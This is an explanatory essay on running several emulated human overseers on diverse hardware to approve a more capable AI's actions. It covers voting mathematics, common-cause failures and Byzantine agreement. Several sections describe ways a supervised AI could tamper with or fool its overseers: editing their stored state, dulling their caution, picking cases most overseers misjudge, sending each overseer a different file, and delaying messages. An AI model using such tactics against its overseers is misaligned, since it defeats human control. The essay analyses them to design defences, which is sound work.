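# Redundant emulated overseers on independent hardware and software as a defense against tampering

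## What emulated overseers are and why anyone would run several

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a particular person's brain into a computer program that thinks and decides as that person would. An emulated overseer would be such a program, used to examine each action that a more capable AI proposes and approve or refuse it. Nobody has emulated a human brain, so these overseers exist only in proposals. They are appealing because they would apply a known person's judgment, yet could run around the clock, run in as many copies as the hardware allows, and restart from a saved state whenever their operators wished.

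Being software also makes an emulated overseer vulnerable, because anyone who can write to its computer's memory can change it. The AI it supervises may be better at breaking into computers than the people who guard them. The proposed defense is redundancy, which means running several overseers on machines that have as little in common as possible and acting only on what most of them approve. An attacker would then have to corrupt most of the overseers. How much protection this provides depends on whether a single flaw affects them all.

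### From a brain to a program

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides brain emulation into three parts. Researchers first record how neurons behave in living animals, using electrodes or fluorescent proteins that brighten when a cell is active. After the animal dies, they preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and image each slice under an electron microscope. Software traces every nerve fibre from slice to slice, and human proofreaders correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a wiring diagram that shows which neurons connect and at how many contact points (synapses). Modellers then assign each neuron an equation and simulate the whole network.

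The simplest equation in common use describes the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, whose voltage V follows

τ · dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R · I

Here I is the current arriving from other neurons, R is the resistance of the cell membrane, V_rest is the voltage the cell settles at when no current arrives, and τ sets how fast charge leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a pulse to its neighbours and resets. Richer models split each cell into compartments and track its ion channels. Nobody knows yet how much of this detail a faithful copy needs. Every overseer in a group would probably run the same neuron model.

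Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the word "emulation" for a model that produces the brain's outputs by running the same internal causal processes. They call a model that only matches the outputs a simulation. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there is none. A chatbot imitating a trusted person would therefore be unsuitable as an overseer, because most of the proposals an overseer reviews are ones nobody has seen before.

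*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, divides the problem into scanning, which means reading out the state of one brain, and "functionalization", which means knowing the rules by which neurons compute and change. It describes the rules that operate over milliseconds as probably tractable, and those that operate over hours and days, by which a brain learns, as the critical uncertainty. Most demonstrations so far leave out learning and hold the strength of every synapse fixed. A human emulation built that way might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could form no new memories. It would be useless as an overseer because it would forget the start of a case file before reaching the end.

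Learning rules that are slightly wrong might do more harm, because they would be harder to notice. The author expects the resulting emulation to resemble a person after long exposure to a drug, recognisably the same but with altered learning, mood and personality. Every copy would be altered in the same way, so a vote among them would support the altered judgements.

### Where emulation stands in 2026

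The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have had its wiring diagram since 1986. Models of the worm now reproduce basic movements in a simulated body. The most advanced model, BAAIWorm, uses fixed synapses and does not copy any individual worm. Even recording a living worm's neurons is difficult, and the best attempts capture about half of them for minutes at a time while the worm is held still.

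Most of the recent progress has been on the fruit fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues at Berkeley built a working model from a connectome of more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses. They gave every neuron the same threshold and time constant, and set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of contacts by one constant for the whole brain. When they switched on the sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the network to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. Tests on living flies confirmed some of the model's predictions and contradicted others. According to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, only the wiring and the contact counts come from the fly, and everything else in the model is either another model's prediction or a single number applied to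 the entire brain. Schons adds in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that the team silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering with the feeding response.

Two announcements in 2026 made fly brain emulation look more advanced than it was. In March the startup Eon Systems announced a fly brain emulation that walks, grooms and feeds in a simulated body, and said it planned to emulate a mouse within two years. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon's published brain code builds on the Shiu model, and the company had not released the new part, which connects the brain to the body. In September Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the largest brain map so far, and within two weeks hobbyists had connected it to video games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault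 reviewed the demonstrations whose code he could find in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), and wrote that "we have not uploaded flies." Most of the demonstrations did not run the full loop from sensation to movement, and the Beat Saber one had trained on a single music track and failed on others.

Work on mammals is much less advanced. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre. A human sample of about the same size contains some 16,000 identified neurons, and proofreaders had finished 104 of them when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote. In 2024, a team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs), covering about five minutes of brain time at 1/120th of natural speed. But Schons explains that the team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of its own members, at a resolution about a million times coarser than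 a cell, and gave each neuron a fifth to a tenth of its real number of synapses. The simulation is evidence about computers, but it doesn't show whether anyone can copy a mind.

Schons expects the first human emulation in the late 2040s if things go well, but says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. He expects it to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains. An overseer that is valuable only because it is a particular trusted person would require a further step, and he gives no date for that.

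### What one would cost, and what would come first

The LessWrong memo has the most direct estimate of the running cost. One human emulation at natural speed would need between 10,000 and 40,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU. Renting 20,000 chips, the central estimate, at $2 an hour each would cost about $40,000 an hour. The number of chips depends more on memory than on arithmetic, because the state of every synapse has to be kept in fast memory even when the synapse is inactive. The memo estimates that an emulation could run at most about five times faster than a living brain.

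The author calls these figures rough and made them with extensive help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The memo puts the synapse data at 3 to 5 petabytes. At 80 gigabytes a chip, that alone would fill 37,500 to 62,500 chips, which is at or above the top of the memo's own range. The range fits better with the 1 to 3 petabytes that Zanichelli and colleagues estimate for a human brain in the web summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025*. Schons also arrives at 20,000 GPUs, for the simplest kind of neuron, but the memo draws mainly on the report that Schons led, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

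Even so, the estimate is useful as an order of magnitude. If each emulation needs 20,000 chips, one per cent of the AI hardware that the author expects to exist at the end of 2026 could run twenty emulations. A redundant group would need 20,000 chips for each of its members.

The author expects human-level AI within twenty years and probably within ten, well before emulation. Even if such AI appeared tomorrow, he or she estimates that the first emulation would take about a year or more: three to twelve months to work out the learning rules, then two to four months to test the method on mice and another two to four months to scan a person. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, also expect newly designed AI to arrive before emulations.

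Because of this order, an emulated overseer would start work when the AI it supervises already matched or exceeded human ability. The memo's one-year schedule also assumes that AI traces the neurons and designs the experiments, so the systems the overseer is meant to judge could have helped build it.

### Why a supervised AI might tamper

An AI can have a reason to tamper with its overseer even without malice. If the overseer will refuse an action that serves the AI's goal, changing the verdict also serves that goal. This holds for almost any goal the overseer would obstruct. An AI whose goals match its overseer's has no such reason, but operators who could be sure of that match would have little need for an overseer.

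An intruder has more ways to tamper with an emulated overseer than with a human supervisor. They could edit the stored file from which the overseer starts, its state while it runs, or the simulator's code. They could also alter the evidence it receives or the verdict it sends, without touching the emulated mind.

As a safety measure, *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that testers with many digital copies of a person could learn what that person really wants by having thousands of separate conversations, putting some copies under stress or on drugs, and directly adjusting the neurochemistry of others. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) likewise discusses digital equivalents of drugs as a way for designers to adjust an emulation's motives. An intruder with the same access could use the same methods to tamper with an overseer. The intruder could try a request on one stolen copy after another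 until some wording won approval, or slightly reduce the overseer's caution while leaving its memory and manner intact. A colleague talking to the altered overseer might notice nothing, but comparing it with an unaltered copy could show the difference at once. This is the main argument for running more than one.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argue that the safety of brain emulation depends on computer security. If owners can keep control of their computers, emulation looks comparatively safe, and open development makes it safer still. If insecurity is deep and unavoidable, openness may add to the danger. They tentatively favour the more hopeful case and recommend open-source code. Their subject is geopolitical stability rather than AI supervision, but emulated overseers would also depend on computer security. Redundancy is meant to reduce that dependence,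 since a group of overseers could survive the loss of some machines where a lone overseer could not. However, the open-source recommendation could work against redundancy, because if everybody runs the same open simulator, a flaw in it would affect every overseer.

### Proposals the defense builds on

*AGI and Lock-in* describes most of the parts of this design in discussing how an institution could stay faithful to fixed goals for millions of years. One option is to store the goals as minds, which might be emulated people, and to boot a fresh judge from the saved state for each hard case, so that earlier cases can't have changed its values. The judge still has to learn about the present case, and a complicated case can be summarized honestly in many ways, which could lead to different judgments. The paper therefore suggests waking many copies, giving each a different summary with the arguments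 in a different order, and letting the copies discuss how to brief one another. To guard against effectively random changes in values, it proposes that many systems with slightly different backgrounds judge independently and that the majority decide. If disagreement persists, a cautious institution can fall back on an option that is certainly not catastrophic, which for an overseer would usually mean refusing.

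All of this addresses drift, the slow and undirected change of a mind's values. Random changes push copies in different directions, so a majority vote cancels many of them out. Tampering is harder to outvote because an attacker chooses which copies to change and pushes them all the same way. The result about random errors doesn't automatically apply to tampering either. The authors argue that with digital error correction and storage in many places, only a worldwide catastrophe or intentional action could destroy the stored values, and an AI tampering with its overseers is acting intentionally.

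The benefit of a fresh start carries over to emulated overseers, at least in part. Restoring a replica from a clean copy removes whatever an intruder did to the running one, even if nobody noticed. It does not help if the intruder also tampered with the saved copy, or if the AI can get in again the same way. Emulated overseers are also human minds by design, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman warn that frequently resetting human minds would raise severe ethical problems.

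Bostrom suggests designing the institution in which emulations work. He observes that a group can behave in ways that none of its members intends, so designers might get good conduct from how they organise the members. He imagines emulations arranged in levels of increasing intelligence, where each level polices the one above and has equipment that offsets its disadvantage. This is closer to the overseer's actual position than a panel of judges is, because the overseer is less intelligent than the system it supervises. The arrangement still needs emulations who will police rather than collude, and *AGI and Lock-in* gives a reason to doubt that even copies of one person would do so. Human goals are partly self-interested, and each copy wants its own happiness. Identical people can therefore have opposed interests, and an attacker might bargain with them one at a time.

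### Three ways to arrange the group

Operators who run several overseers can vary the machines or the emulated minds, and each choice exposes different attacks. In every row below, all the replicas receive the same case and a voter collects their verdicts.

| Arrangement | What a comparison can catch | What it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| Same mind, identical machines | A hardware fault in one machine; tampering that reached only some of the copies | Any flaw in the shared chips, operating system or simulator; the person's own blind spots; false evidence sent to all |
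| Same mind, different substrates | The same, and also an attack that works on only one kind of chip, operating system or simulator | A bad scan; an argument that misleads this particular person; flaws in parts that the substrates still share; false evidence sent to all |
| Different minds, different substrates | The same, and also a bad scan of one person, or a blind spot or weakness peculiar to that person | Mistakes that most people make; flaws in parts that the substrates still share; false evidence sent to all |

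None of the three protects the voter. An intruder who controls the mechanism that counts the verdicts can ignore them.

Coverage grows down the table, but alarms become harder to interpret. Two copies of one mind on identical machines, given the same inputs and random numbers, should produce bit-for-bit identical outputs, so any difference means a fault or an intruder. On different substrates, small differences in arithmetic may make the outputs diverge, and operators have to decide how much divergence is normal. Emulations of different people normally disagree, so a two-to-one split on a hard case could mean that an attacker has captured one or two of the overseers, or that three honest overseers see the matter differently.

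Giving each copy its own briefing guards against a slanted case file, since an intruder would have to slant every briefing, but it also gives honest copies a reason to disagree. Operators could use pairs of identical copies with identical briefings to detect tampering and a varied panel to make the judgment, but this would require even more emulations.

### Whether an emulation deserves the job

The LessWrong memo's author doubts that emulations belong in this role. The author argues that developers can see much more of a language model's internal state than of an emulated person's, and will have put far more effort into designing, aligning and testing the model. The author adds that people are not obviously trustworthy. Even a perfect copy of a good person would be living in circumstances that no human has experienced, and an imperfect copy might be "effectively drunk or insane". The author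 gives only a 10 per cent chance that copies of trusted people offer a safety benefit that nobody could get more easily by other means.

The best reply comes from the tests described in *AGI and Lock-in*. Operators could put an emulation through thousands of separate conversations, each starting from the same state of mind, while monitoring its neurons for signs of lying. No living official has ever been tested this way. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the conversations alone should reveal a person's goals and desires extremely well. If so, operators could fill the gap in testing, but it would be expensive. At the memo's prices, a thousand one-hour conversations would cost about $40 million at the central rate, and following one copy through a year of experience would cost between about $70 million and $350 million, depending on its speed. The tests would also describe the overseer only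 as it was when they took place, so they could provide evidence of good character but wouldn't protect against someone editing the overseer afterwards.

Emulations may also be useful as overseers even if they judge no better than an AI. An AI overseer may share training data and methods with the AI it supervises, and so share its faults. A copied brain has a different origin, but so does a living person. The memo puts the cost of a senior expert at $200 an hour and the cost of emulated thought at $8,000 to $40,000 an hour, and nobody can rewrite a living expert's memory from a keyboard. Unlike an emulation, though, a living expert cannot judge the same case twice from exactly the same state of mind, so a change in the expert's verdict is weak evidence of tampering.

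## Probability theory: how much voting helps when failures are linked

Three unreliable overseers can make a reliable group if they rarely fail on the same case. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, John von Neumann (1952) worked out the mathematics for computer parts that sometimes send the wrong signal. His basic method was to feed the same input to several identical machines and take the majority answer.

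For an overseer, the failure that matters most is approving a harmful action, whether because it misjudged the case or because somebody tampered with it. Suppose each of three replicas fails on a fraction p of harmful proposals, and one replica's failure makes the others no more or less likely to fail. Exactly two fail with probability 3p²(1 − p), because there are three ways to choose the one that gets it right. All three fail with probability p³. The majority therefore fails with probability

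3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If three overseers fail independently, each with probability p = 0.01, their majority vote fails with probability about 0.0003, roughly a thirtieth as often as one overseer. With five overseers, the probability falls to about 0.00001. Voting makes no difference at p = 0.5 and makes failure more likely above that.

Operators could also require unanimous approval. A harmful action would then get through only if all three replicas failed, which happens once in a million cases when p is 0.01 and failures are independent. Requiring unanimity also causes more wrongful refusals. If each replica independently refuses 1 per cent of harmless actions, a panel of three refuses about 3 per cent of them.

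Von Neumann's formula also allows for a faulty voter. If the voter reverses the result with probability ε, the group fails with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³). A voter that is wrong once in a thousand cases would raise the three-replica figure from 0.0003 to 0.0013, so most of the remaining failures would come from the voter. Adding replicas cannot bring the failure rate below the voter's own error rate, because every answer passes through the voter last.

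The formula also assumes that the parts fail independently. Without that assumption, the best general guarantee von Neumann could give was that the group fails no more often than the sum of all the parts' error rates, which is a higher limit than the error rate of one machine.

### Failures with a common cause

Engineers at nuclear plants and on oil platforms have to plan for equipment that fails together. A fire or a mistaken maintenance procedure can disable a pump and its backup at once. The simplest tool they use to estimate this risk is the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each component's failures come from causes that disable the whole group, and the remaining 1 − β affect that component alone.

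If p = 0.01 and β = 0.05, a common cause disables every replica with probability 0.0005. Separate causes disable all three replicas in fewer than one in a million cases, so the total probability is about 0.0005, 500 times what it would be if failures were independent. Using four or even ten replicas would barely lower it. The table gives the corresponding figures for majority voting, as wrongful approvals per million harmful proposals.

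| Replicas | All failures independent | 5% of failures shared | 15% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 298 | 769 | 1,715 |
| 5 | 10 | 508 | 1,506 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 500 | 1,500 |

The group's failure rate never falls below βp, so a group can improve on a single overseer by at most a factor of 1/β, or 20 when β is 5 per cent. At that β, going from five replicas to seven would prevent about eight wrongful approvals per million. The two extra replicas would need another 40,000 chips, at 20,000 per emulation.

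Measured values of β vary widely. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, quotes a range of 0.07 to 0.4 from a 1981 report for the UK Atomic Energy Authority. He also repeats the report's example of a two-out-of-three system that must fail less than once in a thousand demands. If its components failed independently, each could fail on 1.8 per cent of demands and the system would meet that target. With a realistic proportion of shared failures, each component's failure rate would have to stay below 0.5 per cent.

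Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations and discussed the failures with the people who ran the equipment. Their suggested values for the share of failures with a common cause run from 11 per cent for pressure safety valves to 20 per cent for fire dampers, compared with the 5 to 7 per cent assumed in the industry's handbook. The installations differed a good deal, and some had no shared failures at all in certain kinds of equipment.

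American nuclear plants do better, at least with pumps. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, estimate that when a motor-driven pump in a pair fails to start, the other fails from the same cause about 1.07 per cent of the time, or 3.47 per cent when the cause is environmental. Each such event disables two pumps, so the 1.07 per cent figure corresponds to a β of about 2 per cent. Recorded common-cause events of all kinds fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020, which leaves less data for estimating the remaining risk.

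None of these figures can be used as the β of a group of emulations. As of July 2026, Ma and colleagues had not reported an estimate even for the digital control systems of nuclear plants, and were still studying whether operating records could provide one. For exact copies of one person, β might be small for failures caused by broken chips, but it would be close to 1 for errors of judgment.

Engineers also disagree about the model itself. A Los Alamos report, *Estimation techniques for common cause failure events*, found that it can overestimate the true probability by several orders of magnitude. One reason to expect overestimates is that the model assumes every common cause disables the entire group, when some members may survive. Littlewood worries about underestimates, because engineers who improve each component may mostly remove the faults peculiar to it and leave the common ones.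 If they halved p from 0.01 to 0.005 that way, β would double from 5 to 10 per cent, and the floor would stay at 0.0005. He found little hard evidence on whether this happens.

### Why separate overseers fail on the same cases

Overseers can fail together even if they have no parts in common, because some cases are hard for all of them. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modeled this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* for programs that separate teams write from one specification. Littlewood gives the example of flight software, where a landing in severe wind shear is harder to program correctly than level flight in good weather, so if one team gets the landing wrong, another team is likely to get it wrong too.

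Eckhardt and Lee define θ(x) as the proportion of all programs teams might write that would fail on input x. For overseers, x would be a harmful proposal with its supporting evidence, and θ(x) would be the proportion of possible replicas that would approve it. The average of θ over all cases is p, the chance that a randomly chosen replica fails on a randomly chosen case.

Now choose two replicas separately and give both the same case. On that case each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over cases gives

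P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

The second equality follows from the definition of variance. If the replicas failed independently, both would fail with probability p², so Var(θ) is the extra probability that they fail together. It is zero only if every case is equally hard. Once one replica has failed, the chance that the second fails rises from p to p + Var(θ)/p, because the first failure is evidence that the case is hard.

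A few hard cases are enough to remove most of the benefit of voting. Suppose half of all possible replicas would fail on 1 per cent of cases, and one in a thousand would fail on the rest:

- One replica fails with probability 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.0060.
- If failures were independent, a majority of three would fail with probability 3 × 0.0060² − 2 × 0.0060³, or about 0.0001.
- In fact the majority fails half the time on the hard cases and almost never on the others, which gives about 0.0050.

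Tripling the number of overseers reduces failures by only a sixth, and after one replica fails, the next has about a 42 per cent chance of failing too. Adding more replicas to the majority vote would not help, because a majority of any odd number of replicas still fails half the time when θ is 0.5. Requiring all three replicas to approve works better, letting through about 0.125 per cent of harmful proposals, and each further replica roughly halves that.

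Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of θ, so they tried distributions that seemed plausible. In one, the average program failed twice in 10,000 runs, and no input caused more than a tenth of all programs to fail. If failures were independent, five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but their model required seventeen. In another example, the best number of versions was seven, because some inputs caused more than half of all programs to fail, and on those inputs every added version made a wrong majority more likely.

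Experiments confirm that the gain from voting is hard to predict. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) compared two sets of test results. Two-out-of-three voting cut failures by a factor of about 19 in one set and by factors ranging from 2 to 64 in the other.

### Choosing overseers with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee's model draws every version from the same population. Littlewood and Miller extended it in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) to versions that teams produce by deliberately different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A(x) or θ_B(x), and

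P(both fail) = p_A · p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both methods, and zero if difficulty for one is unrelated to difficulty for the other. If the cases that are hard for one are easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the two methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In the worked example, if three kinds of overseer each still failed at a rate of 0.0060 but each found a separate 1 per cent of cases hard, a majority of the three would fail with probability 0.00003. The probability would be 0.0050 if they all found the same cases hard, and 0.0001 if their failures were independent.

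Littlewood applied the same reasoning to hardware and concluded that if identical pairs of either of two designs would be equally reliable, a mixed pair will be at least as reliable on average. With five places to fill and three designs, two of A, two of B and one of C is better than three of A and one each of B and C. This favours using as many different people and substrates as possible. But the advice applies when the buyer knows nothing about how particular components perform in particular conditions, and a known difference in quality can outweigh it.

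He was also cautious about how much to expect from mixed pairs. In his example, which used invented data, the mixed pair failed 6.6 per cent of the time, while the matched pairs failed 7.6 and 9.1 per cent. If failures had been independent, the rate would have been 2.9 per cent. He thought negative covariance might be very rare in practice. People who differ in profession and temperament still have much the same memory limits and biases, so there is little reason to assume that they find different cases hard.

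Overseers that start out different could also become more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging can make individual versions more reliable but less diverse. Training every overseer on the same set of past mistakes might improve each one, but the remaining mistakes would be those missing from that set, and all the overseers could share them.

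### When the AI chooses the case

The probabilities so far are averages over cases that arrive at random. Eckhardt and Lee explicitly assume that inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. But an overseer's cases come from the AI it supervises, and an AI trying to get a harmful action approved can search for the version of the proposal that overseers are most likely to get wrong. Their rarity in ordinary work then offers no protection, and the failure rate to plan for is the rate on the worst case the AI can find.

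In the first worked example, where all the overseers struggle with the same 1 per cent of cases, the AI would choose one of those cases. A single overseer's failure rate would rise from 0.0060 to 0.5, and a majority of three would do no better. If the AI can find cases that fool more than half of all possible overseers, a majority vote helps the AI, as the next table shows.

| Chance that one replica fails on the chosen case | Majority of three fails | Majority of five fails | All of three fail |
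|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.216 |
| 0.9 | 0.972 | 0.991 | 0.729 |

A cautious operator might insist on unanimity because, as the last column shows, requiring every replica to approve can never make a wrongful approval more likely than it would be with one overseer. But when a case fools nine replicas in ten, three replicas will all approve it almost three times in four.

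Differences between overseers help more against an adversary than against chance. In the earlier example of three kinds of overseer whose hard cases lie in different places, the AI can pick a case that defeats half the overseers of one kind, but it also needs approval from a second kind, which fails only once in a thousand times. The majority therefore fails with probability 0.001, compared with 0.5 if all three kinds had the same hard cases. An AI that could make a thousand attempts, each with a fresh chance of success, would still get through about 63 per cent of the time, so operators would have to limit attempts or respond to failed ones.

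The protection holds only if the different kinds of overseer have no hard cases in common. Suppose one proposal in a billion would fool nine in ten overseers of every kind. It would raise the average failure rate by only about one in a billion, far too little for random testing to detect, but an AI that found it would fool a majority of three overseers 97 per cent of the time. Low average covariance is therefore weak evidence of safety against an opponent that can search for such proposals, especially one that can practise on a stolen copy of an overseer.

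The beta-factor model has the same limitation when the threat is tampering. A valve's β reflects how often accidents affect something that several valves share. An intruder can target a shared part, such as a common simulator, no matter how rarely it has failed by accident.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published his jury theorem on majority voting in 1785. It concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If every voter has the same chance of being right, greater than one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently, the majority's chance of being right increases with the size of the group and approaches certainty. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, calculate that with 100,000 voters who are each right 51 per cent of the time, the majority would be wrong in about one of every eight billion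 decisions.

They regard that conclusion as absurd and blame the independence assumption. Their example is a government that asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and keeps them from talking to one another. If all of them rely on published accounts that make the banks look healthy, most will be wrong together. Isolation stops the advisers from influencing each other, but they still share evidence and theories. Overseers on separate machines who read the same case file also share evidence, so isolating them doesn't make their errors independent.

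One repair is to treat the votes as independent once their common causes are fixed, as Eckhardt and Lee do when they fix the input. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that Condorcet's other assumption, that voters are competent, can then fail. The common causes sometimes include misleading evidence, such as a witness who lies convincingly, and in those cases each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. The more facts one fixes to make the votes independent, the more of these cases appear.

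Dietrich and Spiekermann respond with a weaker assumption, which they call a tendency to competence. Voters may do badly on some cases, but cases where they are right 60 per cent of the time must be at least as common as cases where they are right 40 per cent of the time, and the same must hold for every other pair of figures equally far above and below one half. Larger groups then still do at least as well as smaller ones, but their reliability levels off below certainty. Eckhardt and Lee had found essentially the same condition under which redundant software beats a single version. In both settings, the majority vote of a very large group ends up wrong on every case where the typical member is more often wrong than right.

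This version of the theorem suits overseers who face ordinary cases, but it gives no assurance against a hostile AI, because a tendency to competence depends on how often easy and hard cases occur, and the AI can change that by choosing what to submit. Operators can do more by improving judgment on the hard cases. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that deliberation and education may matter for this reason, even though discussion makes votes less independent. If deliberation or education lowers each overseer's chance of failure on the worst case from 0.6 to 0.4, majority voting starts to help again. But discussion also lets a compromised member try to persuade the others.

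Condorcet's theorem also assumes that voters report what they believe, which an overseer under an intruder's control would not do. Suppose an intruder makes one of three replicas approve everything, while the other two each fail independently 1 per cent of the time. A harmful action then needs only one more approval, which it gets with probability 0.0199, about twice the failure rate of a single honest overseer. With five replicas, the probability that a harmful action is approved is about 0.0006 if the intruder controls one of them and about 0.03 if the intruder controls two. An intruder who controls three has a majority and can approve any action.

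## Agreement when some overseers may be lying

An overseer under an intruder's control can do more than cast one bad vote. It can tell one colleague that it approved an action and another that it refused, or pass on an altered copy of the evidence. Computer scientists call this kind of failure a Byzantine fault, after a story told by Lamport, Shostak and Pease in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). Generals camped around a city can communicate only by messenger and must agree on whether to attack, although some of them may be traitors. The problem comes down to how one commander can give an order to several lieutenants under two conditions:

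- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

In a computer system, the commander is whatever supplies the input, and the lieutenants are the machines that process it. Overseers get the proposed action and the case file from the AI. An AI that wanted a harmful action approved could act as the treacherous commander and send each overseer a different file, written to exploit that person's blind spots.

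Sending different files to different overseers would undo the benefit of choosing overseers with different weaknesses. In the earlier example of three kinds of overseer, a majority vote failed with probability only 0.001 even when the AI chose the case. If the AI can send each overseer a separate case that fools that overseer half the time, the majority fails half the time. The overseers need to confirm that they are all judging the same file before they vote.

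### Why three generals cannot agree

Suppose a commander has two lieutenants, and one of the three men may be a traitor. Lieutenant 1 receives an order to attack, but Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander said "retreat". If Lieutenant 2 is lying, Lieutenant 1 must attack, because a loyal commander told him to. But the commander may be the traitor, and may have given them different orders, which Lieutenant 2 is reporting truthfully. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so he has to attack in both. By the same reasoning, a loyal lieutenant who receives an order to retreat has to retreat, whatever his colleague reports. So when the commander is a traitor who sends different orders, one loyal lieutenant attacks and the other retreats.

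Lamport and colleagues warn readers to distrust informal arguments like this one because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. However, they cite a rigorous proof of this result.

The limit extends to larger groups. Suppose six generals had a method that could cope with two traitors. Three generals could then use it by playing two of the six parts each. One traitor among the three would control only two parts, so the method would let three generals cope with one traitor, which is impossible. In general, coping with f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals. The same limit applies to rough agreement, where the lieutenants only have to attack within, say, ten minutes of one another.

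### How four generals do it

With four generals and at most one traitor, a short procedure is enough:

1. The commander sends his order to each of the three lieutenants.
2. Each lieutenant tells the other two which order he received.
3. Each lieutenant follows the majority of the three orders he now has, and retreats if there is no majority.

If Lieutenant 3 is the traitor, the other two each have two true copies of the order and one lie, so they obey the commander. If the commander is the traitor, he may send three different orders, but the lieutenants are all loyal and report honestly, so they end up with the same three orders and reach the same result. Overseers could use the same procedure with case files, and refuse the action where the lieutenants would retreat.

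Three overseers following this procedure can withstand a lying AI or one captured overseer, but not both at once, because then two of the four participants, counting the AI, would be traitors. Four overseers can withstand both at once. Each takes a turn as commander and tells the other three which file the AI sent it. Every honest overseer then has the same list of four files, and they judge the file that appears at least three times, or refuse if no file does.

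If there may be two traitors, each report in step 2 has to go through a similar exchange of its own. By the round-by-round count in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, lecture notes from Imperial College London, one order takes 9 messages among four generals and 156 among seven. That is little traffic for a computer network, especially if the overseers exchange short digital fingerprints of the files instead of the files themselves.

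If the AI sends every overseer the same false evidence, the procedure will lead them to agree on a false file. Lamport and colleagues recommend using several separate sources for any important input, such as several radars in a missile defence system. For overseers, this would mean getting evidence from logs and instruments that the AI doesn't control. The overseers could still read different summaries of the case, as *AGI and Lock-in* suggests, provided that they first agree on the full file and somebody other than the AI writes the summaries.

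### What signatures change

A traitor does most of his damage by lying about what someone else said, which he can't do if every message carries an unforgeable signature. With three generals, Lieutenant 2 could show Lieutenant 1 the commander's signed order to retreat. Both lieutenants would then have two contradictory orders from the commander, know that he was the traitor, and take the same default action.

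Lamport and colleagues prove that when generals sign their messages, the loyal ones can agree no matter how many are traitors. Three overseers could therefore settle on one file even if the AI lied and an intruder controlled one of them. Two different files with the AI's signature and the same case number would also prove attempted deception.

But a signature is only data, so a machine could in principle forge anyone's. Lamport and colleagues say that a random malfunction will almost never produce a valid signature, but that protecting against a "malicious intelligence" requires cryptography. An AI trying to get past its overseers is the second kind of threat, and AI models have already found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use.

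### When messages arrive late

All these procedures depend on a lieutenant being able to tell when a message is missing. In practice, that requires a deadline and roughly synchronized clocks. An AI that could slow down part of the network might make honest overseers miss the deadline without breaking into any of their machines.

Setting no deadline and waiting for every overseer cannot be made to work reliably. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that if messages can take any length of time, no deterministic procedure can guarantee a decision when even one overseer might stop without warning. This holds even if every message eventually arrives intact and nobody lies, because the other overseers cannot tell a stopped one from a slow one.

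The proof assumes that a procedure with this guarantee exists and derives a contradiction. A group is undecided if it could still either approve or refuse. Changing one member's opinion at a time can turn a set of initial opinions that leads to approval into one that leads to refusal. If no set along the way left the group undecided, a single member's opinion would settle the result at some step. But that member might stop before sending anything, and the others would then have to reach the same decision in both cases. So at least one set of initial opinions must leave the group undecided. Fischer and colleagues then show that from any undecided state, and for any message waiting to be delivered, some order of events delivers that message and still leaves the group undecided. Somebody who controlled the order could therefore keep the group undecided forever while eventually delivering every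 message.

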